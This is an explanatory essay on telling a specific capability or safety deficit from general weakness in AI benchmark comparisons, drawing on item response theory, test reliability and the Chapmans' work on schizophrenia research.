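# Telling a specific capability deficit from general difficulty in benchmark comparisons

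## Background: comparing models across tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to score and compare AI models. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at reasoning, and others measure safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime. A model may score badly on a safety benchmark for at least three reasons: it may lack a particular ability the benchmark requires, it may be weaker at most things, or the benchmark may be hard for every model. Telling these apart is a problem in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, and psychologists faced it with human patients long before anyone tested a language model.

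The usual approach is to compare two models on two tests. The numbers here are invented:

| | Safety test | Reasoning test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 73% | 73% |
| Model B | 50% | 62% |
| B trails A by | 23 points | 11 points |

Model B scores lower than Model A on both tests, but it trails by twice as much on the safety test. Model A gets the same score on both, so the safety test does not look like the harder one. B may have a problem with safety in particular, on top of being a weaker model, but these four scores are not enough to establish that. B's developer might well draw that conclusion anyway and order more safety training.

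### Why one score is not enough

We can't tell whether B's 50% is low without knowing how other models do on the same test, and average scores vary a lot even between tests with similar aims. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful prompts from HelM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. The models in the suite passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average on three of the sets, but only 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. A model that passed 80% would be well above average on HarmBench and well below it on the other three.

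Model A's 73% shows that the safety test is not too hard for every model, but a model that was weaker at everything would also score below A. Evaluators therefore add a second test. The safety test is the target test, the one on which they suspect a specific deficit, meaning performance below what the model's general ability and the properties of the test predict. The reasoning test is the control test, which measures how the same model does when the suspected deficit plays no part. General ability is whatever helps a model on all the tests in the comparison, so models with more of it tend to do better on each one. A model with little general ability has a generalized deficit and does poorly across many kinds of test.

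### Items, ability and the response curve

Psychometricians call a single question or task in a test an "item". For example, "What is 7 × 8?" is an item in a school exam. In HarmBench, each item is a harmful request, and a refusal counts as a pass.

"Ability" has a broader meaning in item response theory than in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) defines it as the knowledge, skill or other quality that a test measures. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is an ability in this sense, even if every model is capable of refusing. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) points out that testers can't observe an ability directly, as they can height or weight, and have to infer it from what people get right and wrong.

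Height is a good stand-in for ability. Suppose there were no tape measures and we had to work out people's heights from yes-or-no questions. "Can you touch a mark two metres up the wall without jumping?" is an easier item than the same question about a mark at 2.4 metres. An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing it. Its discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Both wall questions have high discrimination, because a few centimetres of height turn an almost certain no into an almost certain yes. "Did you play basketball at school?" has low discrimination, because although tall people say yes more often, plenty of short people also played and many tall people never did.

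The two-parameter logistic model, a standard item response model, combines both properties in one formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

P is the test-taker's chance of passing the item, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Plotted against ability, P forms an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs fastest at b and levels off near 1. A larger b shifts the curve towards higher ability without changing its shape, and a larger a makes the climb steeper. The ability scale is arbitrary, but its zero is usually set at the average of some population, and most values fall between −3 and +3.

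On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker of ability 0 has P = 1/(1 + exp(0)) = 1/2, and a test-taker of ability 1 has P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A test made up only of such items would, on average, give these two test-takers 50% and 73%, the safety scores of B and A in the table. On a steeper item, the same step in ability raises the chance of passing by more. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which applies these curves to language models, describes an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. An increase in ability from that item's difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.92.

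In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the items of eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models. Discrimination, the steepness of an item's curve, varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. They also tested the simpler Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination, and rejected it on all eight. If an item's discrimination, a, is 0.3, raising a model's ability from the item's difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.57. If a is 3, the same increase raises it to 0.95. So the size of a gap in percentage points depends on the items as well as on the two models.

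The values of a and b come from a reference group, the people or models whose results determine how hard a test is and how well it separates test-takers. For the two-parameter model, Livingston puts the minimum at about 250 responses to each item and notes that many experts would want more. Studies of language models often have fewer test-takers than that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to stabilize their estimates by adding assumptions about which values were plausible. Without those assumptions, many of the items that seemed to separate models best in one half of their models did so much less well in the other half.

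The formula describes each test-taker with only one number, their ability. According to Livingston, the theory's main assumption is that once you know someone's ability, nothing else about them affects their chance of answering any item correctly. Few tests satisfy this exactly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain a useful consequence of the assumption in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. As long as a is positive, a test-taker with more ability has a better chance on every item, though the size of the advantage can vary between items.

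### Measurement error and reliability

Test scores also contain measurement error, just as a bathroom scale may read 70 kilograms and then 71 for the same person. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, describes reliability as the consistency of scores across testing occasions, test editions and raters. Each of these has a counterpart with language models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran their models at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and sampled 1,000 items from any benchmark larger than that. HELM Safety averages the ratings of two other language models. A second run, a different sample or a different pair of raters would shift the scores somewhat.

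Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers, so it depends on who takes the test. Suppose the bathroom scale has a typical error of 1 kilogram. Among ordinary adults, whose weights have a standard deviation of perhaps 15 kilograms, the real variance is 225 and the error variance is 1, so reliability is 225/226, or more than 0.99. Among jockeys whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the same scale has a reliability of one half. Current models are like the jockeys on the three HELM Safety sets with pass rates above 90%. Almost every model passes almost every item, so the scores can reflect few real differences. Such a set has little discriminating power for these models, meaning that as a whole it separates them poorly, though it might separate weaker ones well.

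### Interactions

When the gap between two models is larger on one test than on another, statisticians call the difference between the two gaps an interaction. If the slower of two cyclists finishes 2 minutes behind on a flat route and 10 minutes behind on a hilly one, the interaction is 8 minutes. The slower cyclist might be bad at hills, or the hilly route might just be five times as long. In the opening table, the gaps are 23 and 11 points, so the interaction is 12 points.

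An interaction is calculated from four scores, so it includes the error in all of them. If each of the two invented tests had 250 items, the standard error of B's safety score (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 3 points. The standard error of the 12-point interaction would be about 6 points, assuming the errors in the four scores are independent. Evaluators should therefore trust the interaction a good deal less than a single score from a test of that length.

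Large interactions occur between real models. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning tasks. Two models, both based on Llama 3 70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven items. Yet the first was better at judging adjective order, while the second was better at logical deductions about three objects. A single ability cannot produce this reversal, so unless it arose by chance, the two models must differ in more than overall strength.

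Finding out what that something is can be harder. The same study compares two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on 250 questions that ask which edit to a name is humorous. They got 109 and 113 right, but one led by about 30 percentage points on questions whose correct answer was option A, and the other led by about 35 on those whose correct answer was option C. The obvious explanation is a preference for particular letters, which has nothing to do with humour. Model B in the opening table provides even less evidence, because it trails on both tests, by different amounts, with no reversal between them.

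### The problem in schizophrenia research

Psychologists first worked through this difficulty with schizophrenia. Patients do worse than other people on almost every kind of task. *Cognitive impairment in schizophrenia*, a 2023 review, puts the shortfall at around one standard deviation in any area of cognition, so the average patient scores below roughly five in six members of the comparison group. In *Windows to the soul*, Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues (2013) call the breadth of the impairment a significant obstacle to progress, because it hides whatever is specific to the illness. For example, patients' poor results on a test of abstract thinking offer little support for a theory that schizophrenia damages abstract thinking, because the patients would probably have done poorly on a different test as well.

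Researchers therefore looked for differential deficits, tasks on which patients fell further behind than they did on others. The design matches the opening table, with healthy people in place of model A and patients in place of model B. Loren and Jean Chapman had studied disordered thought in schizophrenia for almost ten years when they began to doubt this design. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), they recalled being puzzled by the field's many contradictory findings. During a seminar discussion with graduate students, they started to suspect that some of those findings, including their own, might reflect only the patients' generalized deficit.

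The Chapmans set out the case in a 1973 book, *Disordered Thought in Schizophrenia*, and in a journal article the same year. A group that is weak all round will fall furthest behind on the tests most sensitive to differences in ability, whatever those tests are about. The Chapmans reported that a "surprisingly large number" of published findings were artifacts of this kind, and they proposed matching the two tests to prevent it. In 1984 they wrote that researchers on other subjects had only recently begun to notice the problem, although it mattered just as much for children, people with brain damage and other low-scoring groups. The same problem applies to weaker language models, which also score low.

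In the problem's original field, the 2023 review still lists as unresolved whether patients have distinct impairments in separate areas or one global impairment.

### Why the difference matters for safety tests

A specific deficit needs a targeted remedy, such as training aimed at that behaviour or a limit on where the model may operate. General difficulty may disappear in the next, stronger model without anyone working on it.

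A low score on BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure bias through questions about social groups, could come from prejudice or from poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the BBQ-accuracy ranking resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is also often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. If the cause of a low score is poor reasoning, a stronger successor will probably score higher even if its developer does nothing about bias, and a reader of the release documents could easily mistake the rise for progress on bias.

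Waiting for stronger models to fix a low score is also risky. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for abilities common to their eight safety benchmarks, one explained only 47% of the variance between models, and three together explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. Given such trade-offs, a developer cannot count on one general improvement to raise every safety score, and a specific deficit mistaken for general weakness may remain in the next, more capable model.

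## What counts as a specific deficit

Defining a specific deficit exactly requires splitting a model's performance on the target test into a general part and a part specific to that test. The psychologist Charles Spearman made this split for people in *The Abilities of Man* (1927). He called the part of a person's score that stays the same across tests g, and the part that changes with the test s. Tests draw on the two in different proportions. In Spearman's earliest data, the ratio of g to s was 15 to 1 for talent in classics and 1 to 4 for talent in music.

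A language model's standing on the target test is likewise g + s. An s of zero means the model does as well on the target as we would expect from its g, based on the reference group. A model has a specific deficit if its s is negative.

### Three readings of a low score

The test turns g + s into a score through its own difficulty and discrimination. With g + s in place of ability, the two-parameter formula becomes:

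P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(g + s − b)))

If all the items have a discrimination of 1, a score of 27% can come about in three ways:

| Reading | g | s | Difficulty b | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test is hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| The model is weak | −1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| The model has a specific deficit | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The score is the same each time because g + s − b is always −1. Other tests can distinguish a weak model from one with a specific deficit, since a low g lowers the model's score on every test and a negative s lowers it on only one. Other models' results on the same test can show whether the test is hard, provided those models don't share the deficit.

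The number of points a model loses is a poor measure of s, because the same deficit usually lowers the score more on a test with high discrimination.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted a version of this formula to more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, with separate discriminations for g and s. Models ten times larger had a g about one unit higher. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, s hardly changed with size but was 1.8 units higher in models with a chat template, a sign that they had been trained to follow instructions. A large model without that training could therefore score badly on IFEval because of a specific deficit that making it larger would not remove.

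### Deficits that every model shares

Suppose every current model lacks something the target test requires, so that each has an s of −1. Setting every s to zero and making the test one unit harder would give the same predicted scores, so we couldn't determine which description is right, however much data we had from these models. This limits methods like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together from the models' scores. If all the models share a deficit, the method can only attribute its effect to the benchmark's difficulty.

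In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game environments with no instructions and no stated goal. Four frontier models scored between 0% and 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 environments, so the test was not impossible. Without that human result, the four scores would have fit an impossible test just as well as a deficit shared by the models.

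The scoring widens the gap between models and humans. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline needs 10 scores 1% rather than 10%. The baseline is also the second-best of ten first-time players. Trouble with the test's format seems a less likely explanation, because with a hand-built set of aids, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Human success alone does not establish a specific deficit. The models could have been worse than people at everything, so a control test is still necessary. In July, the blogger Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the new model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but more than 90% on both earlier versions of the benchmark. If the earlier versions are a fair control, GPT-5.6 had a large deficit, relative to people, in whatever ARC-AGI-3 adds.

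Whether a group appears to have a specific deficit can depend on which item the analyst assumes is normal. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for finding items that two groups pass at different rates even when their members are matched on ability. These methods usually need an anchor, which is an item assumed to work the same way for both groups. In one of the paper's examples, three items do work the same way for both groups, and one group has an advantage of 0.6 units on a fourth item and 0.8 on a fifth. An analyst who wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor will conclude that this group is 0.8 units more able in general and has a deficit of 0.8 on each of the three normal items. That conclusion predicts exactly the same answers as the correct one.

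A control test is an anchor, so it can mislead in the same way. If developers have trained their models heavily on puzzles like those in the control test, the models' advantage on the control will seem like a deficit on the target. Conversely, a control hides the deficit if it is so similar to the target that it requires the same missing ability. Spearman found that two tests, crossing out every "a" on a page and crossing out every "e", shared much of their s as well as g.

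Using several control tests helps, but it still requires an assumption. Wallin and Huang describe a method that chooses the general difference between the groups that minimizes the total size of the item effects. This amounts to assuming that the median effect is zero. The method gives the right answer in their example because three of the five items are normal, and it would fail if most were not.

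The shared failure on ARC-AGI-3 did not last long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, though only with a special test setup. Without comparable results on other tests, we can't tell whether the rise reflects higher general ability (g), a smaller deficit or both.

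### What the reference group decides

GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which Alberto called both scandalously good and scandalously bad. The company's previous model had scored 0.43% three months earlier, while people reliably score above 90%. The test is hard for models but easy for people, so GPT-5.6 did very well compared with other models and very badly compared with people. The first comparison helps someone choose between models, but someone deciding whether a model can take over a person's job needs the second.

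The reference group used to estimate a test's difficulty should exclude the people or models whose deficit is in question. Chapman and Chapman recommended in 1973 that researchers estimate the properties of their tests from healthy people's results alone. If patients' results were included, part of their deficit would be counted as difficulty. Likewise, an evaluator who suspects that one developer's models all share a weakness should leave them out when estimating how hard the test is.

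Healthy people and patients tend to find the same questions hard, but it is much less clear that people and language models do. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset, then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on the harder competition problems of MATH. *RIDE* (2025), using 35 models, found a correlation of 0.34 between difficulty for models and human ratings of difficulty in mathematics.

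I would treat the exact figures as approximate, because school grade and solution length are rough proxies for how often people fail a question.

Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a test is easy for models because it looks easy to people.

### Weak, strong and average models

The definition gives less obvious answers when the models differ in strength. Take a control test and a target test on which an average model scores 50%, both with a discrimination of 1:

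| Model | g | s | Control test | Target test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak everywhere | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Strong, but poor on the target | 2 | −3 | 88% | 27% |
| Strong, but average on the target | 2 | −2 | 88% | 50% |

The weak model has no specific deficit, although its target score is as low as any in the table. It may still be unsafe to release if the target measures refusal of dangerous requests. Whether a deficit is specific depends on the cause of the low score, but a low score can be unacceptable whatever its cause.

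A normal score on a test that separates people well can refute the claim that someone is weak everywhere. Psychologists have argued about schizophrenia in these terms. In *"Generalized Cognitive Deficit" in Schizophrenia*, Gold and Dickinson (2012) replied to colleagues who had pointed to mounting evidence that patients perform relatively normally in some areas.

Real models show uneven profiles like that of the strong model with a poor target score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variance between models. The sum that explained the most variance reflected general capability, with positive weights on every benchmark listed. The next had positive weights on tasks in which a model acts on a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest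 on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. Those models were worse at vision and advanced maths than their general capability would suggest, although this second pattern was only borderline significant.

A model with an average target score can still have a specific deficit. A model with a g of 2 should have scored 88% on this target, so a score of 50% is 38 points lower than predicted. That prediction fails if the target depends on g as little as talent for music did in Spearman's data, because we should then expect even a strong model to score near the average.

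Comparing a single test with a combined score can also mislead. *Cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* reports that patients show a shortfall of one standard deviation in each area of cognition, but about 1.5 on combined scores. People's high and low results on separate tests partly cancel when combined, so combined scores vary less and the same shortfall amounts to more standard deviations. Similarly, a model one standard deviation above average on every test could be 1.5 above on the combined score, and would then seem to have a small deficit on each test.

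### General ability as a cause or a summary

This approach works only if scores on different tests are correlated. Spearman mocked the idea of a sports quotient, since a boy who wins all his school's running and jumping events might be hopeless at cricket, tennis and shooting. If AI benchmark scores were similarly unrelated, g would predict nothing and a negative s would mean very little.

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and it is 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Safety benchmarks correlate less strongly with one another.

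A single common factor, g, compactly describes such correlations. In a hypothetical table of Spearman's, a completion test correlates 0.8 with g and a memory test 0.6, so they correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with each other. But you can't tell from the arithmetic what g is. Spearman wrote that it was "primarily not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and compared it to betting on a card while seeing only its back.

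*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the claim that test scores are correlated and g summarizes the correlations from the stronger claim that g is a single capacity that causes them. People often confuse the two. In humans, the proposed causes have included mental energy, fast processing and a particular brain network. Sceptics reply that the correlations could arise without a single capacity. Each test might draw on many small processes, some of which other tests also use, or separate abilities might help one another develop.

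For language models, a more concrete candidate for the cause is size. Hardy and colleagues found that the relationship between size and g was very stable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, agrees that the dominant factor in benchmark data appears to track size, but treats this as a problem because researchers trying to measure an ability may only be measuring the number of parameters. Time is another possible cause, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. In this small sample, then, time accounts for some of the pattern but not most of it.

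To find a specific deficit, evaluators need g only as a summary of test scores. If a model's other scores predict 88% on the target and it gets 50%, the shortfall needs explaining whether or not g is a real capacity. But g, and therefore s, then depends on which tests are included, and including the target adds a further distortion. Krakauer subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. Subtracting a shared average from five equally weighted scores automatically produces about −0.25, because a model's gains on one test relative to its average must be offset by losses on the others. Unusual strength on one benchmark can therefore look like a deficit elsewhere, so evaluators should estimate g from tests other than the target.

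The stronger claim matters for predicting what the next model will do. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines all the scores, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, but I find no result here that establishes which world is the real one.

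## How unequal discriminating power imitates a deficit

Suppose we asked people who are 1.95 metres tall and people who are 1.80 metres tall whether they could touch a mark 2.4 metres up a wall, and whether they had played basketball at school. The shorter group might trail by 80 percentage points on the first question and 15 on the second. The first gap is larger because the wall question has higher discrimination, not because shorter people have a specific problem with walls. With a safety test and a reasoning test, we can't see the underlying ability, so we can easily mistake the same pattern for a specific deficit.

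### The Chapmans' argument

In their 1973 article, Chapman and Chapman argued from two premises. The first is that the weaker group is weaker in general, so it would trail on almost any test. The second is that tests differ in discriminating power. The cause of the general weakness doesn't matter. It could be slow thinking, but Silverstein (2008), in *Measuring Specific, Rather than Generalized, Cognitive Deficits and Maximizing Between-Group Effect Size*, also mentions that sedation and low motivation affect patients' scores.

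The weaker group will therefore fall further behind on the test with more discriminating power, whatever its subject. A researcher who gives patients a highly discriminating test of abstract thinking and a less discriminating test of memory will find an apparent deficit in abstract thinking. If the memory test is the more discriminating one, the same patients will appear to have a memory deficit.

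The Chapmans wrote that several dozen such studies appeared each year, and that artifacts clouded the findings of most. Unequal discriminating power could also explain the contradictory results that had puzzled them. Two teams could study similar patients, choose different tests and report opposite deficits, even if both teams' data were correct.

### A worked example

Suppose model A has an ability of 1, model B has an ability of 0, and neither has a specific deficit. Every item on both tests has a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between the two models' abilities. The items have a discrimination of 2 on the target test and 0.5 on the control test.

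On the target test, A is 0.5 above the difficulty, so its chance of passing an item is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73.1%. B is 0.5 below the difficulty, which gives 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 26.9%. On the control test, the number inside exp shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and both models end up much closer to 50%:

| | Target test (a = 2, b = 0.5) | Control test (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
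| Model A (ability 1) | 73.1% | 56.2% |
| Model B (ability 0) | 26.9% | 43.8% |
| B trails A by | 46 points | 12 points |
| Average of A and B | 50% | 50% |

B trails by almost four times as much on the target test as on the other test, even though it is only weaker in general and has no specific deficit. Both tests average 50%, so an evaluator who checked that they were equally hard would have found no problem.

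An evaluator who assumed that the target's items had the same discrimination as the control's, 0.5, could fit all four scores perfectly by giving B a deficit of s = −3 and treating the target as an easier test, with a difficulty of −1. In fact, the models differ only by one unit of general ability.

A significance test does not protect against this error. If each test has 250 items, the standard error of the 34-point interaction is about 6 points. Longer tests would shrink the standard error but not the interaction, so the evaluator would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion. Repeating the study with the same two tests would also reproduce the result.

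Changing the control test can reverse the result. On a control with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 3, A would score 81.8% and B 18.2%, a gap of 64 points. B would then trail A by less on the target than on the control, so B would seem to have a particular strength in whatever the target measures.

The same explanation could account for the four scores in the opening table, where B trailed by 23 points on the safety test and 11 on the reasoning test. We would expect these scores without any specific deficit in B if A has an ability of 1 and B has an ability of 0, the safety test has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the reasoning test has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of −1.

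The artifact can also make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose B's developer adds safety training that does nothing, and the developer's next model is as strong as A only because it is bigger. In the worked example, the target score would rise by 46 points and the control score by 12, so the developer would probably conclude that the training had worked.

A fourfold difference in discrimination is probably high for two whole benchmarks. The tenfold range that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found was among single items, and much of it averages out over a whole test. But a smaller difference can also produce the artifact. With discriminations of 1.2 and 0.8, and everything else as before, B would trail by 29 points on the target and 20 on the control. With 1,000 items in each test, that 9-point interaction would be about three times its standard error.

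### Reliability and true-score variance

The Chapmans based their argument on classical test theory, an older approach that works with whole test scores and doesn't require a curve for each item. In this theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true-score variance is the test's reliability multiplied by the observed variance of its scores, and in 1978 the Chapmans proposed it as a measure of discriminating power.

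Suppose two tests both have an observed standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100, but one has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.4. Their true-score variances are 90 and 40, so their true scores have standard deviations of 9.5 and 6.3 points. If a large group of patients is exactly one true standard deviation below healthy people on both tests, the patients' average will be 9.5 points lower on the first test and 6.3 points lower on the second, because random errors cancel out in the average. Researchers usually divide such gaps by the observed standard deviation, here 10 points, to get an effect size. The same gap of one true standard deviation therefore gives an effect size of 0.95 on the first test and 0.63 on the second.

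In general, the observed effect size is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. In an example from Meyer's *Reliability* (2010), an effect size of 0.67 on a perfectly reliable test falls to 0.60 at a reliability of 0.8 and to 0.47 at 0.5. Psychometricians call this shrinkage "attenuation".

True-score variance predicts the gap in points, whereas reliability alone predicts the effect size, so the two measures of the gap can differ on which test shows the larger deficit. Suppose the less reliable test had an observed standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10. Its true-score variance would be 0.4 × 400 = 160, and the patients would trail by 12.6 points, more than the 9.5 on the reliable test. Their effect size on it would still be only 0.63, against 0.95. The larger deficit would therefore appear on the less reliable test in points and on the reliable test in effect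 size, although neither deficit is specific. Looking back in 1984, Chapman and Chapman wrote that a group with a generalized deficit trails furthest on the tasks with the greatest reliability and the greatest variance.

This calculation assumes that the weaker group is equally far behind on the true scores of both tests. But a group with no specific deficit can still be further behind on one test than the other, because a test's true scores reflect both g and s. For example, two tests could have the same reliability, 0.9, and the same standard deviation, 10 points, while one correlates 0.8 with g and the other 0.4. A group that is one standard deviation below average on g and average in everything else will trail by 8 points on the first test and 4 on the second. The tests have identical true-score variances, so comparing those variances would not reveal the problem.

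According to Baron and Treiman's *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (1980), the artifact arises when the target test is more sensitive than the control test to group differences in abilities other than the one being studied. For a suspected safety deficit, the relevant comparison is therefore how strongly each benchmark depends on general ability. Even a target test that separated models extremely well by their safety training would not produce the artifact if it depended on general ability no more than the control did.

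Baron and Treiman identified two further problems that equal discriminating power would not solve. One group may be more familiar with the materials or the task. A difference in the ability under study may also be due to a difference in a more general or less general ability. They found these problems in research on child development, learning disabilities and the theory of intelligence as well as in psychopathology.

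### Why difficulty is a poor guide to discriminating power

Measuring discriminating power takes a lot of data, whereas average scores are enough to show which of two tests is harder. Researchers have often used difficulty as a substitute, which is somewhat reasonable.

If 100 people attempt an item and 50 pass, the item separates each of the 50 who passed from each of the 50 who failed, for a total of 2,500 pairs. If 90 pass, it separates 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, and if 99 pass, it separates only 99 pairs. Dividing these numbers by 100 × 100 gives p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who pass. This is the variance of the item's scores, and it is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half.

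The response curve leads to the same place. Its slope at any point is a × P(1 − P), so at a given discrimination, a small difference in ability matters most for a test-taker with an even chance of passing. Here are the scores of models A and B, with abilities of 1 and 0 as before, on three tests that all have a discrimination of 1:

| Difficulty of the items | Model A | Model B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
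| −2 (easy) | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 0.5 (middling) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 3 (hard) | 12% | 5% | 7 points |

An evaluator who used the middling test as the target and the easy one as the control would find a spurious deficit of 17 points. The table also suggests why people came to believe that harder tests discriminate better. Many tests are easy for healthy adults, and making an easy test harder improves discrimination by moving it towards the middle, but making it harder past that point reduces discrimination.

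The Chapmans said their remark about middling difficulty holds "other things being equal", but other things often aren't equal. In a test that asks people to predict 100 coin tosses, every item has a pass rate of about 50% and so has the maximum variance. Scores will also differ from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. But the test involves no skill, and its reliability is zero. According to *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, researchers often assess discriminating power by the range or variance of observed scores. If they looked at the spread alone, they could wrongly conclude that the coin test has discriminating power.

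In real tests, difficulty and discrimination can be only loosely related. *The Ethiopian Cognitive Assessment battery in Schizophrenia (ECAS)* reports both for each of seven cognitive tests. The hardest, in which people tap a series of blocks in the order they have just seen, had a discrimination of 1.16, while a much easier trail-making test had a discrimination of 2.37. The least discriminating, an animal-naming task at 0.94, ranked fourth in difficulty. Across all seven tests, the correlation between difficulty and discrimination is only about 0.16. That figure is rough because there are so few tests and the margins of error are wide, but nobody could have identified the discriminating tests from their difficulty.

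Researchers had typically assumed that the harder of two tasks discriminates better, often without measuring whether it did. Two studies from 2005 examined this assumption using verbal fluency tasks, in which people produce as many words as they can that begin with a given letter or belong to a given category, such as animals. The data showed that the easier task can have the greater discriminating power. Choosing a control by its difficulty could therefore make the artifact worse.

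Average difficulty also conceals how widely the items spread. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, compared tests whose items all have the same discrimination. A test with items of varied difficulty separates people near any one level of ability less well than a test whose items all suit that level. The effect can be very large. Suppose that all the items on two tests have a discrimination of 2. On the first test, every item has a difficulty of 0.5, like the target in the worked example. On the second, half the items have a difficulty of −1.5 and half have a difficulty of 2.5, so the average is still 0.5. The gaps between two pairs of models would be as follows:

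| Abilities of the two models | All items at 0.5 | Half at −1.5, half at 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 46 points | 4 points |
| −1 and −2 | 4 points | 23 points |

The first test separates the stronger pair, A and B, far better than the second does. On the second test, both would pass most of the easy items and fail most of the hard ones, scoring 52% and 48%. The second test separates the weaker pair much better, because its easy items are about the right difficulty for them. Which test has more discriminating power therefore depends on which models take it.

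In *A Theory of Test Scores*, also from 1952, Lord therefore derived an index of discriminating power with a separate value at each level of ability. He also pointed out that two tests of the same ability, given to the same people, can produce scores that bunch at opposite ends of the scale. Someone who saw only one set of scores might think the group was mostly incompetent or mostly very able, depending on which test it came from.

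### How well true-score variance works

True-score variance is a single number for a whole test. Kang and MacDonald (2010), in *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, used a simulation to check how well it measures discriminating power. They simulated the results of two groups with different levels of ability on many tests, which varied in difficulty, reliability, observed variance and number of items. Some tests were free-response and others were forced-choice, where test-takers pick from the options offered and can be right by luck. Because the researchers had set the abilities themselves, they could compute an ideal index of discriminating power for comparison. This can't be done with real patients because their true abilities are unknown.

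True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in what Kang and MacDonald call replicable ability scores, which represented real ability in the simulation. This is a correlation of about 0.32. If true-score variance and discriminating power were correlated this strongly and both normally distributed, the test with the higher true-score variance would be the more discriminating of two tests roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

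Lengthening a test can change its true-score variance and its discriminating power by very different amounts. Suppose a 25-item test, scored by the number of correct answers, has a true-score variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.5. Adding 75 similar items makes true scores spread four times as widely, which raises the true-score variance to 16. The error variance rises only to 4, because errors on different items partly cancel. The reliability is now 16/20 = 0.8, so a gap of one true-score standard deviation shows as an effect size of 0.89 instead of 0.71. The true-score variance has grown sixteenfold, but the effect size has grown by only about a quarter. If both versions were scored as percentages, the true-score variance would not change, although the longer test would still discriminate better.

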